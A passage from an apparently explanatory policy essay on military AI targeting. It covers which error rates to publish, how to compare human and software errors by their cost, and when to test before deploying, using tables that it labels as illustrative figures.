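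Militaries have strong reasons to keep some error figures secret. Suppose a system misses 10% of vehicles overall, but 2% in clear air and 40% in smoke. An enemy who saw that breakdown would use smoke, and the overall rate would soon exceed 10%. The eight Marines who evaded DARPA's detector needed only a rough idea of what it had learned to recognise. Details of alert thresholds or of the decoys that work best would also help an enemy.

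Publishing the overall rate at which a system mistakes civilian objects for military ones would help an enemy much less than publishing a detailed breakdown, although a very low rate could encourage fighters to disguise themselves as civilians. NORAD's conference counts became public during the Cold War without revealing how to fool a radar. The military could reasonably publish overall rates with their definitions, denominators and dates, and give the breakdown by weather, terrain and countermeasure only to cleared auditors and congressional committees. Bad overall rates would still embarrass people, who might want to keep them secret for that reason, but avoiding embarrassment is a poor justification for secrecy.

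Hayes goes further on nuclear warning, urging nuclear-armed states to share their warning procedures with adversaries. Leaders who know how the other side checks an alarm can more easily avoid triggering one.

Developers may know of weaknesses that the public does not. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that contractors normally have every incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, so a company should be believed when it warns that its model is too unreliable for such weapons. This is a sensible reason for caution about language models,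 but Crootof cites no error rate, and the warning does not apply to Maven's image-recognition software.

### Does AI err less than the people it assists?

Supporters of faster deployment argue that delay also harms people. The White House memorandum describes AI as a way to carry out precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, and Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

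People make many such errors without AI. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. But that figure cannot serve as the standard for AI to beat, because it is a share of harmful incidents rather than of all strikes. If one strike in ten harmed civilians, it would imply a harmful misidentification in 5% of strikes, but if one in 100 did, only 0.5%.

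A fair comparison would test people alone, the software alone, and people using the software on the same cases with the same time limit. The answer key would have to come from independent evidence. The testers would then weight each kind of error by how serious it is. The figures below are made up, for 200 real targets and 800 civilian objects, with *C* at 20 and *M* at 2 as before.

| | Civilian objects approved | Real targets missed | Total errors | Total cost |
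|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 16 | 60 | 76 | 440 |
| Software alone | 24 | 10 | 34 | 500 |
| People with software | 12 | 20 | 32 | 280 |

The software alone makes fewer than half as many errors as the people alone but does more harm, because more of its errors are of the more harmful kind. An official who said that AI "errs less" would be right only about the number of errors. Here, people and software work best together, but the experiments on people following wrong advice show that this can't be assumed.

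To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 4% to 2%, each group in the comparison would need to review about 1,140 civilian objects. Testers should also report the total number of wrong strikes expected in use, because a tenfold rise in strikes would outweigh a halved error rate. Whether the result is an improvement depends on what the extra strikes achieve and whether people would otherwise have carried them out by slower means.

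The Pentagon's newest plan for autonomous weapons relies on competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a realistic test, but strikes on the wrong building often go unnoticed, so commanders could end up expanding the system that fires most readily.

Suppose unaided staff make 40 wrong strikes a month, and a new system has an 80% chance of halving that number and a 20% chance of doubling it. Deploying the system immediately, without testing it first, would prevent an average of eight wrong strikes a month, so there is a sound case for deploying it quickly despite the risk of making things worse.

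| Policy over two years | Wrong strikes prevented, on average |
|---|---|
| Deploy now and never find out which system it is | 192 |
| Test for six months, then deploy only if it is the good one | 288 |
| Deploy now, find out after six months and withdraw it if it is the bad one | 336 |

Testing first does better than deploying without monitoring if the system will be in use for more than a year. Deploying immediately does better still, provided someone counts the wrong strikes well enough to recognise a bad system within six months.
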